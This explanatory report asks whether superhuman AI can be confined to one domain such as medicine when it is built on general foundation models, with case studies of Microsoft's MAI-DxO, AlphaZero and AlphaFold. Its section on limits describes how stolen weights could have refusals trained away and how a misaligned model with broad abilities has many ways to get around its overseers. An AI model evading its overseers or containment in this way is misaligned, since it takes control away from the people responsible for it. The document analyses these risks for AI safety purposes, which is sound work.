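# Whether superhuman AI can stay limited to one domain when it is built on general foundation models

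## The claim that superintelligence can be kept to one domain

A domain-specific superintelligence would be an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far outperforms human experts in one field, such as medicine, and stays within that field. It is an alternative to two better-known goals: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which means one that far surpasses people at them. Several large companies openly pursue those general goals. Some developers think specialist systems could deliver much of the same benefit, such as earlier diagnoses and better batteries, with far less risk that people lose control of them.

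The most prominent of these developers is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own models. On 6 November 2025 he announced a new "superintelligence team" and explained its purpose in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Suleyman writes that such systems are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", and his lead example is medicine. He argues that the project "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" because Microsoft AI envisages "a more focused series of domain specific superintelligences". Containment here means securing and controlling a system, and alignment means making it care enough about humans not to harm them.

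Suleyman made a stronger claim to Reuters. *Microsoft launches ‘superintelligence’ team targeting medical diagnosis to start* reports that the team would focus on specialist models with superhuman performance and "virtually no existential risk whatsoever" (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). The examples were AI that solves battery storage or develops molecules, which Reuters took as a nod to AlphaFold, DeepMind's models for predicting protein shapes. Microsoft was not pursuing an "infinitely capable generalist", because Suleyman doubted that anyone could control autonomous machines that improve themselves. Suleyman claimed a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence in two to three years, but granted that it still needed breakthroughs.

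"Less severe" is a much weaker claim than "virtually no", and the essay is the more careful of the two. In it, Suleyman pairs specialisation with "real restrictions on autonomy" and hopes that together they "can avoid some of the risks". He treats containing a system that keeps getting smarter as an unsolved problem, and says that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to it. He also concedes a collective action problem, because less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and a company can confine only its own systems.

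### How developers build current systems

Whether anyone can confine a system to medicine depends on how it is built. Most of the strongest AI systems now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can then be adapted to many tasks. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of that training, the model predicts very large amounts of text or other data piece by piece. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors. Text from the internet and books covers pharmacology, tax law, chess and programming, so a model that gets better at predicting all of it picks up some ability in each.

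Fine-tuning then changes the same weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A developer might fine-tune a foundation model on thousands of case histories to improve its diagnoses, or on examples of polite refusals to change how it answers certain requests.

An orchestrator is software that prompts and coordinates one or more models to carry out a task, without changing their weights. An orchestrator for diagnosis might show a model a patient's symptoms, ask it which test to order next, give it the result, and have a second model look for mistakes in the reasoning. The essay's main evidence for progress in medicine is an orchestrator called MAI-DxO.

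Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model that went through these stages in the usual order. The model has about a trillion parameters (weights), of which 35 billion are active at a time. Microsoft AI first pretrained a base model and measured how well it predicted unseen code, mathematics, science and question-answering text. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, on tasks such as repairing software until the tests pass. The company expects the gains in reasoning "to generalize to other domains over time". This generalization is useful in a general model, but it would be the main obstacle for a developer who wants to keep a model within one field.

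A developer can skip broad pretraining and train a model from scratch on a single kind of data, as DeepMind did with protein structures. The dispute is about fields like medicine, where the work depends on language and the best systems have so far come from general models.

### Three premises

The claim rests on three premises, which can be true or false separately:

1. AI can be superhuman in one domain (the skill premise).
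2. Developers can limit such a system to that domain (the confinement premise).
3. The limit makes the system easier to control (the control premise).

People use "superhuman" for very different levels of ability. In an interview with Bloomberg (2025), Suleyman said that superintelligence in the industry's sense means learning any new task and beating all humans combined at all tasks. Çıtak reported in *Microsoft’s AI chief says “superhuman” AI is already here* (2025) that Suleyman also considers AI already "superhuman" at specific tasks. A pocket calculator is superhuman in that weaker sense. For the skill premise, a sensible standard between these two is that the system outperforms the best human specialists across the domain's tasks, under conditions fair to both.

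"Domain" is harder to define. A useful definition is a set of tasks that someone can mark out in advance by subject and kind of output, so that an observer can tell whether a given request falls inside it. Predicting protein structures fits this definition well. The three "application domains" in Suleyman's essay fit it progressively less well. Medicine has recognisable limits, though "planning and prediction in operational clinical settings" includes a good deal of logistics. Clean energy covers battery materials, power grids, supply chains, carbon removal and fusion. The third is an AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. It is hard to think of a request that falls outside that description, so the companion would need roughly the abilities of a general assistant even though it is a single product.

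Case reports of real systems test the skill premise most directly. They also test the confinement premise if they describe what the system is built from and what else it can do. Both premises have to hold for the same system, so a protein model with no other abilities and a general model that diagnoses well cannot be combined as evidence of a confined medical superintelligence.

Most other research concerns confinement. Theoretical arguments address whether deep skill in one field requires breadth. Correlations across models measure coupling, the tendency of abilities in different domains to be gained or lost together, but only in the models companies have chosen to build, and companies could build different ones. Training experiments give more direct evidence of causation, because researchers change the training in one domain and look for transfer, a change in ability in another. Other experiments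 test confinement by trying to remove abilities from a finished model.

Verification methods matter most to the control premise. If nobody can check that a limit exists, a regulator or a hospital has no good reason to relax other precautions because of it. Removal experiments also matter, since removing an ability offers weak protection if a little retraining restores it. But the control premise also depends on what kind of limit its defenders have in mind, which no experiment settles.

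### Three kinds of limit

A hospital might use an AI assistant that reads a patient's record, suggests the next test and proposes a diagnosis. If someone asked it to write a program to break into the hospital's computer network and it didn't produce one, there could be three quite different reasons.

A model may have a capability limit, meaning that it can't do work outside its domain even under strong elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools or fine-tuning to find the most a model can do. This definition needs a threshold, because with enough fine-tuning a developer can teach almost any large model almost anything. A reasonable threshold is the amount of data and computing power needed to train the same ability from scratch. If turning the model into a capable hacker takes about as much of both as training a new hacking model, then starting from the existing model gave no advantage,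 and the limit is real.

A clinical model may instead have a behaviour limit. It can write code, having learned how from its pretraining data, but its developer has trained or instructed it not to. When asked for code, it replies that it can only help with clinical questions.

A deployment limit restricts a model to one use through the product built around it. The model still has wider abilities and might use them for anyone who reached it directly. The hospital's software accepts patient records and displays tests and diagnoses, but it has no text box for other requests.

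The three assistants would look the same to a doctor on an ordinary shift, but they carry different risks when something goes wrong. If a thief copies the weights of the model with a capability limit, the thief gets only a diagnostic tool. With a behaviour limit, the thief gets a general model trained to refuse some requests, and can try to train the refusals away. With a deployment limit, the thief gets an unrestricted general model, because the restricting software stayed behind at the hospital. The type of limit also matters if training has gone subtly wrong and the model pursues a goal its developers never intended, which is the case that worries Suleyman most. A model that knows only medicine has few ways to get around its overseers, while one with broad abilities in programming and persuasion has many. The broader model is restrained only by its training, which in this case has already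 partly failed, or by the software around it.

The control premise is circular when it relies on behaviour or deployment limits. A behaviour limit works only if training has reliably made the model keep to its developer's intentions, which is part of the alignment problem. A deployment limit works only if the surrounding software can contain a capable model, which is part of the containment problem. Neither limit can be the reason alignment and containment become less severe, because each presupposes some success at them. Only a capability limit makes the problem itself smaller.

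The weaker limits are still useful. If an assistant should only ever discuss patients, a monitoring program can raise an alarm at anything else, and testers have fewer kinds of output to examine. A product with one narrow interface also gives ordinary users little room for misuse. But these are familiar benefits of good engineering, and they fall well short of "virtually no existential risk". A capability limit does not guarantee safety either, since a system that designs molecules better than any chemist might also design poisons without leaving its domain. Suleyman's second restriction, on autonomy, matters separately because a specialist that acts on its own in a power grid could do more damage than a generalist that only answers questions.

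Suleyman's essay supports more than one reading of which limit he means. It promises a controllable AI "that won't, that can't open a Pandora's Box", which describes both a behaviour limit ("won't") and a capability limit ("can't"). The reference to AlphaFold suggests a capability limit. An orchestrator such as MAI-DxO doesn't change the abilities of its underlying models, so any confinement it provides is a deployment limit. "Optimized for specific domains" is compatible with all three. In a syndicated version of the essay on interest.co.nz, Suleyman gives "domain-specific breakthroughs" as an example of the safer path, but a fully general system could also produce those.

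### Microsoft AI's position in 2026

The team's ambition was general from the start. Until the autumn of 2025, a contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). Suleyman told them that, with the cap gone, the team would focus on "developing the absolute frontier". On the day of the launch, he also told Axios, in an interview for *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". This seems at odds with the doubts about self-improving machines that Reuters reported. A year later, Suleyman was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous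 capability, according to Abhijith's *Really, really nervous* (2026).

During 2026 Microsoft's emphasis moved away from domains. In a March memo to staff, Suleyman wrote that the superintelligence mission "requires us to build frontier models, at scale", from which the company would derive "enterprise tuned lineages" (Nadella and Suleyman, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*). The company's June keynote redefined humanist superintelligence as AI "explicitly designed to serve people and organizations, and not to replace them" (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). Neither the memo nor the keynote repeats or withdraws the argument that specialist systems are easier to contain. By 23 November Suleyman was writing on X that everyone in the industry is working towards safe AGI that truly benefits humanity (Sina, *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议*, 2026).

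Microsoft AI still plans to specialise its models, but it now builds a general model first. In an August interview with Foley (2026), *Microsoft 2.5*, Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, spoke about building frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. Microsoft AI tunes its models for spreadsheet work and for the consultancy McKinsey, and it lets outside developers tune the weights. Anyone who can retrain a model can also try to train away its refusals, so limits on the model's behaviour depend partly on the customer.

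Microsoft's safety case now depends more on its models' conduct. In September the company released a 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), meant to guide its models from 2027, as Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, describes a chain of command and constraints that keep humans in charge. These limits on behaviour would apply to a general model as well as to a medical one.

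Medicine is still Microsoft AI's flagship domain. In October the company was still using the phrase "medical superintelligence", in a post titled *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). At the June keynote it announced that it would develop a "frontier model for health" with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and then deploy it in the clinic's hospitals. The company presented this as customisation, which suggests that the health model will be built on a general model but does not confirm it. If it is, its capabilities will be limited only if its developers remove abilities or prevent them from forming.

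## Case report: what Microsoft's medical diagnosis system is built from

MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is the system that Suleyman's essay presents as progress towards medical superintelligence. It solved hard diagnostic puzzles about four times as often as the physicians Microsoft first recruited, which makes it useful evidence for the skill premise. It is much weaker evidence for the confinement premise, because it consists of prompts and some supporting software running on a general language model, with no medical model. Microsoft used OpenAI models for the headline results.

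*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI, first described the system. Suleyman is a co-author. *Science* published a later version under the same title on 22 October 2026, with a newer underlying model and results from more physicians for comparison.

### One model in five roles

Most medical AI takes in a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once and returns a diagnosis, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A doctor usually starts with far less, and has to work out what to ask and which tests are worth ordering. MAI-DxO imitates this in rounds. In each round, the orchestrator prompts a single language model to play five physicians:

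- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite, points to evidence that doesn't fit, and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that would add little.
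- Dr. Checklist silently checks that the tests exist under the names given and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After this debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or, if its confidence has passed a threshold, commits to a diagnosis. Any answers and results go into the next round.

Nori and colleagues ran one case on the day the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published it, and they print the transcript. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel ranked IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that scars organs) first, Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare overgrowth of certain immune cells) second and lymphoma third. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester, but a blood test for IgG4 was quicker and cheaper,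 so the panel ordered that first. The level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester moved to the top, and the panel asked for a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. Both results fitted that diagnosis.

The orchestrator can also run with a budget tracker, which estimates the price of each test before the panel orders it and lets the panel cancel the test. In the most accurate and most expensive configuration, called the ensemble, several panels work on the same case independently and another panel chooses among their diagnoses.

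Nori and colleagues state that MAI-DxO "does not update model weights", so it involves no training. They developed it mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then ran the same structure on models from several other companies.

### The benchmark

To test the system, the team built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, from 304 consecutive NEJM cases published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these teaching cases from Massachusetts General Hospital because they are difficult and instructive. The physician or AI system making the diagnosis is given two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else.

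A second language model, the Gatekeeper, answers those requests. It has the full case file, including the final diagnosis, but is instructed to release only what a clinician could have learned from that question or test. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. When someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. The team chose this approach after early trials in which the reply "Not Available" revealed that a line of inquiry departed from the original case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

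Synthetic results are still a weakness. A model with access to the correct diagnosis made up the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays in the transcript above. Real test results are often ambiguous, and made-up ones may be tidier because they must fit the rest of the case, which could raise everyone's score. This matters less for comparisons between physicians and AI systems, since both used the same kind of Gatekeeper.

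A third model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from one to five against the published one. A score of four or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The Judge was OpenAI's o3, the same model that produced the best diagnoses, so it might have favoured answers in its own style. Microsoft's physicians checked this by grading 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from humans. They disagreed with the Judge on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

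The benchmark also assigns a cost to each diagnosis. A round of questions counts as a $300 physician visit, and software prices each test by matching it to an American billing code and a hospital price list from 2023. Running the models cost about 15 cents a case.

For comparison, the team recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same Gatekeeper through a chat window and took about 12 minutes per case. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other reference sources, mainly because the answers were online.

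### How much of the lead came from the general model

Nori and colleagues also tested 15 models without the orchestrator. They gave each model a prompt of about a dozen lines, with instructions to act as a diagnostic assistant, the format for asking questions and ordering tests, and a reminder to gather enough information before diagnosing. The prompt contained no advice on how to diagnose. Of these models, o3, a general reasoning model, performed best.

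| 2025 preprint | Accuracy | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With the physicians' score rounded to 20%, the ensemble led them by 65.5 percentage points. o3 with the short prompt led them by 58.6 points, which is 89% of the ensemble's lead and about 95% of the lead held by the standard panel without a budget. Most of the accuracy advantage that made the system look superhuman was therefore in the general model before Microsoft added anything medical to it.

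The comparison is flawed because the AI scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent, which the team had held back during development. Nori and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 (the standard panel scored 83.9%), so the headline comparison probably slightly understates their lead over physicians. The 89% share should hardly change, since it would rise only to 90% if o3 alone and the ensemble each gained two points. The 56 cases also help check for memorisation, because the journal published most of them after the models' training data ended.

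However, percentage points can understate the orchestrator's benefit. With the short prompt, o3 got 21.4% of cases wrong, while the ensemble got 14.5% wrong, about a third fewer. The standard panel also spent 40% less on visits and tests than o3 alone, and the budgeted panel spent about 70% less than o3 alone with slightly better accuracy.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Prompted on its own, o3 kept attributing the illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO raised the possibility of a toxin in the first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795. The researchers read through cases like this one and found that o3 alone tended to stay with its early hypotheses, while MAI-DxO more often looked for evidence against them.

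In that case, the orchestrator mostly contributed procedure. Its instructions to keep several hypotheses open, look for the test that separates them, and ask questions before paying for a scan would also be good advice for someone repairing an aircraft engine. The knowledge that hand sanitiser contains alcohol, and that certain blood tests reveal it, was already in o3. In this report's terms, MAI-DxO is a form of elicitation because it gets more medical skill out of a general model than a plain request does.

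The pattern across models supports this reading. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by 11 points on average, and weaker models gained the most. Without a budget, the gains were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, the two OpenAI reasoning models. The 3.3-point gain on o3 could be due to chance, although the ensemble's larger gain was significant. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the structure to reason through a case at all, while the strongest need it mainly for discipline. They also suggest that training for general use may leave a model with habits that are bad for diagnosis, which the orchestrator overrides. If so, specialisation has some value, but MAI-DxO does it in the prompt.

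Progress in general models made a bigger difference than the ensemble. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from 2024, scored 49.3% with the short prompt, compared with 41% for the best individual physician. Moving from GPT-4o to o3 added 29 points, about four times what the ensemble added to o3. These scores show that a company can reach this level of diagnosis without making a separate medical model. They don't prove that broad training alone produces medical skill, because OpenAI may well have deliberately included medical material in o3's training.

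### The 2026 results

For the *Science* version, Microsoft ran MAI-DxO on OpenAI's GPT-5. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), by the Chinese technology column 字母榜, gives the results from the paper's public manuscript. GPT-5 alone diagnosed 78.9% of the NEJM cases correctly, at an estimated cost of $8,409 per case. With MAI-DxO, it diagnosed 83.2% correctly at $5,430 per case. A version of MAI-DxO with a budget diagnosed 80.9% correctly at $2,241 per case.

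This time some physicians could use reference sources, which removes one of the stronger objections to the preprint. Physicians scored about 22% without references and about 36% with them. MAI-DxO led the physicians with references by 47 points, and GPT-5 alone accounts for 43 of those points, or 91%. The earlier result therefore holds with a new model and a fairer comparison. The orchestrator added 4.3 points to GPT-5's score, less than the roughly 14-point difference between physicians with and without references.

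One patient had months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and confirmed scurvy.

Microsoft also tested the system on the cases of 325 emergency patients, where it scored about 80% and physicians about 47%. This test is useful because NEJM cases are so unusual. But without GPT-5's own score on those patients, we can't tell how much of the 33-point lead came from the orchestrator and how much from GPT-5. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a separate test in which an OpenAI model, given emergency patients' profiles and histories, got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases,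 against 55% for physicians. This is consistent with the NEJM results, but the cases and scoring were different, so the 67% can't substitute for GPT-5's missing score.

These results partly support the skill premise, but they don't show that MAI-DxO outperforms the best specialists. The physicians in both versions were mainly generalists, and they worked alone. In a hospital, a generalist who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the system should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team.

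The preprint lists other limits. None of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a minor condition, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there, and they don't know whether its gains extend to everyday complaints. The cost estimates leave out a test's risk to the patient, the discomfort and the wait. The team left images for future work. They conclude that the results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy of MAI-DxO" in real use. The emergency cases address part of this because they are closer to ordinary hospital work, but they too are past cases with known answers. A planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will have real patients talk to the system directly, and will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. Microsoft had published no clinical results from the study by late October, according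 to 字母榜.

Nori and colleagues nevertheless call the performance "superhuman" and attribute it to the model's breadth within medicine. They argue that medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors divide into generalists and specialists, whereas a frontier model combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. Their experiments don't test whether a model's knowledge of law or programming helps its diagnoses, and it might not.

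### What keeps the system to medicine

MAI-DxO runs on an unchanged general model, which can still write software or draft a contract if prompted differently. Researchers therefore don't need to test it to find out what else it can do, as they normally would with a specialised model. In Microsoft's study, general models also graded the answers (o3) and managed the patient files (o4-mini).

*SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), Microsoft's published benchmark software, describes the underlying model as the thing being tested and as a separate part that users can swap. The default is GPT-5, which the software reaches through OpenRouter, a service that gives one account access to models from many companies. The same account could also be used to ask GPT-5 for computer code.

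MAI-DxO is limited by how it is deployed. Its prompts direct the model towards diagnosis, and the software around the model accepts only questions, test orders and a final answer.

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* argues that orchestrators improve safety and transparency, and that being able to run on any model "promotes auditability and resilience". This argument has some merit. A hospital can read what Dr. Challenger objected to and see whether the panel dealt with it, which a bare answer would not show. It can also change suppliers if a model turns out to be unreliable. Nori and colleagues add that hospitals would not have to keep up with each new release.

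But interchangeable models make it harder to track whether the system is still confined to medicine. A hospital that replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would probably get better diagnoses. It would also get a model that is better at programming, though the interface would look the same. Any safety review it had done of the old system would be of little use in judging what the new one could do outside medicine. And since most of the accuracy comes from the general model, a hospital that wants the best diagnoses has a reason to keep upgrading.

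The product's scope is also likely to widen. In SDBench, everything MAI-DxO read came from the Gatekeeper, whose replies were limited to the case. Patients in an emergency department can type whatever they like, including requests unrelated to their health, which the software will need to recognise and refuse. According to 字母榜, Microsoft also wants later systems to choose treatments, adjust them as the illness develops, and take account of the patient's wishes and the care available locally. These are reasonable goals for a medical assistant, but they bring its work closer to general planning and advice and leave fewer requests that it can reject as out of scope.

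### Whether a later version could use a medical model

A defender of the confinement premise can reply that MAI-DxO is an early version, that Microsoft used general models because they were available, and that it could later put a purpose-built medical model under the same orchestrator. The results don't rule this out, because all 15 models that Nori and colleagues tested were general ones, with no medical model of similar size for comparison. The study shows that a general model is sufficient for this level of skill, but not whether one is necessary.

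Nori and colleagues cite purpose-built programs, some decades old, that reached expert level in sequential diagnosis within kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. Eric Horvitz, a coauthor, worked on several. These programs combined explicit probabilities with decision theory. They were confined in the strong sense, because a table relating findings to lymph node diseases, for example, contains no other knowledge. They didn't spread widely. Each one needed experts to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases, which was slow and expensive. A model pretrained on broad text avoids this step, which is much of why developers now start from one.

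Microsoft now trains its own models. In October 2026, Microsoft AI listed five among its latest, for reasoning, code, voice, transcription and images, and none for medicine. The voice and transcription models produce a fairly narrow range of output, but neither makes diagnoses. The obvious in-house candidate for MAI-DxO is the reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which is a general model. Replacing GPT-5 with it would make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI but would not confine the system more closely to medicine.

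Microsoft's partnership with the Mayo Clinic is a better candidate for a system confined to medicine. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes the planned system as "a frontier AI model designed specifically for healthcare". Mayo contributes medical expertise, clinical data and information that follows patients over time, while Microsoft contributes its AI, its cloud computing and what it calls its superintelligence capabilities. The description would fit a model trained from scratch on medical data and a fine-tuned general model equally well, but the two would differ greatly in how confined they were.

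Fine-tuning seems much the more likely of the two, because Microsoft usually builds a general model first and tunes it afterwards. Patient records would also be a poor substitute for broad pretraining, since a system that talks to patients and reasons about unfamiliar diseases needs ordinary language and a lot of science that hospital notes don't explain. But unlike an orchestrator, fine-tuning could weaken the model's other abilities. Microsoft would have to measure those abilities before and after the medical training to find out.

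## Case reports: superhuman systems that really are confined to one domain

MAI-DxO diagnoses well but isn't confined to medicine, because it relies on a general model. A few systems are both superhuman and confined to one domain. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, and AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Neither can do anything outside its field. These cases can help explain which fields allow narrow superhuman AI.

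### Two chess programs and a protein model

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of a board game and no examples of play. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure then explores likely continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

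(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and −π·log p shrinks as its initial move probabilities get closer to those produced by the search. The last term keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games, so the program generates its own training data and always has an opponent of its own strength.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of Google's AI chips. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. A computer had already beaten the human world champion in 1997, so AlphaZero's play was well beyond human level. The same algorithm also beat the leading programs in shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

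The algorithm is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate, very narrow network for each game. The chess network's input is a set of grids showing where the pieces stand, and its output is a list of chess moves, so nobody can ask it a legal question. It has a true capability limit, because teaching it law would take about as much data and computing power as starting again.

A narrow system can also be built with a transformer, the kind of network that underlies most language models and that AlphaZero did not use. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only on chess positions. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion labels. Their largest network has 270 million parameters. It takes a 77-symbol description of the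 board and a possible move as input, and predicts the chance of winning. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the best, without searching ahead.

This network earned a rating of 2895 at fast chess against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish helped choose its moves in positions that were already won. Its rating against other programs was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data and 1755 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model. The result suggests that language models' breadth comes from their training data and not from the transformer design.

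Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong source of correct answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source. They count this as a safety advantage, because the network is unlikely to develop surprising new abilities, but it is a serious handicap for a developer who wants to surpass the best doctors. Self-play avoids this handicap. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's self-play method, also has a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The strongest chess program in 2025 was still a specialised one, a newer version of Stockfish, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

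AlphaFold learned from experimental measurements because it could not learn by playing against itself. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes a protein's amino acid sequence, along with related sequences, and outputs the positions of the protein's atoms (except hydrogen). The team trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists had determined experimentally, often spending months or years on a single protein. They then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept its most confident predictions, and trained a new network on those predictions and the experimental structures. They also built geometric constraints into the network's design, such as the limits that two sides of a triangle place on the third.

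DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a blind contest to predict protein structures that biologists have recently solved but not yet released. Its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that this success rested on decades of experimental work, and that few other fields have a comparable archive of results.

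### Four shared conditions

The three systems have several things in common:

- Their inputs and outputs form a closed set. Every chess position fits on 64 squares, and a protein sequence is a string of about 20 kinds of amino acid.
- Their developers had a simulator or dense labelled data. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, and the other two had large sets of positions or proteins with answers attached.
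- A program could score every answer objectively, by the result of a game, Stockfish's estimate, or the distance between predicted and measured atoms.
- The work needs no ordinary language.

These systems are skilled mostly because their tasks have a closed format, enough examples and a reliable score, so a network can learn what it needs without training on anything else. They probably stay confined mainly because their tasks don't involve language. A system that has to understand what a patient means must learn language, and it would also learn a great deal about other subjects from the same text.

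Three successes can't show that all four conditions are necessary. None of these networks began as a general model, which is a fifth feature they share. Their developers never had to narrow them, so these cases are not evidence that anyone could make a general model equally narrow.

### Medicine, drugs, batteries and cyber defence

In an interview with Reuters, Suleyman gave diagnosis, battery storage and molecule development as examples. An AI expert confined to cyber defence would also be valuable. All four fields are less self-contained than chess, to varying degrees.

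| Field | Closed inputs and outputs | Simulator or dense labels | Objective score | No ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | No | Many records, unreliable labels | Sometimes | No |
| Drug design | For molecules | Partly | Yes, but slow | For molecules |
| Battery materials | Mostly | Yes, but approximate | For single properties | Mostly |
| Cyber defence | No | Yes | More for attack than defence | No |

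Medical diagnosis is a poor fit for a system confined to one domain. Patients describe their symptoms in their own words, and the key fact may be their job, a trip or a bottle of hand sanitiser. Hospitals have many records, but the diagnosis in a record is often one doctor's opinion. A model that learns to reproduce those opinions may not surpass the doctors, just as the chess transformer couldn't outplay its teacher. There is also no good simulator of a sick person, and Microsoft's benchmark relied on a language model instead.

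Parts of medicine are much better suited to confined systems. A program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan has a fixed input and a short list of possible answers, and a biopsy can often show whether its answer was right, so a superhuman program confined to that task is quite plausible. But a set of such programs would not choose which scan to order or connect related findings, and those tasks are most of what MAI-DxO does.

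The chemistry is the part of drug design that looks promising for a narrow system. A model can take the shape of a protein and propose molecules that might bind to it without using any text, and a developer can leave dangerous material out of its training data. Laboratories have measured binding for many molecules, though very unevenly across proteins. Learning whether a molecule works safely in people is much harder. Clinical trials give a fairly objective answer, but they take years and most candidates fail, so a model gets very few examples. Choosing which disease mechanism to target and designing the trial also require reading and judgement.

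Battery materials are the best fit of the four. A model can predict a crystal's properties from its composition and structure, and researchers can produce labels in bulk because quantum-mechanical calculations can estimate whether a crystal will be stable before anyone makes it. But the calculations are approximate, and a good battery also has to survive hundreds of charges, resist fire and be cheap to manufacture. A confined model could well become superhuman at screening materials, but "solving" battery storage would involve chemistry, engineering and economics.

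Researchers can simulate cyber defence well by building a test network and attacking it as often as they like, and a program can check whether each attack worked. Defences are harder to score, because a month without a breach may mean that the defence is good or that nobody attacked. The inputs include source code, system logs and deceptive emails, and their range is open-ended because attackers deliberately look for something the defender hasn't considered. Narrow programs can recognise known kinds of malicious software, but finding and repairing unknown flaws requires an understanding of programs in general, and general models already pick up much of that skill when they learn to code. Confining a system to cyber defence would also improve safety less than confinement to other domains, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

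### Mathematics: the specialised systems of 2024

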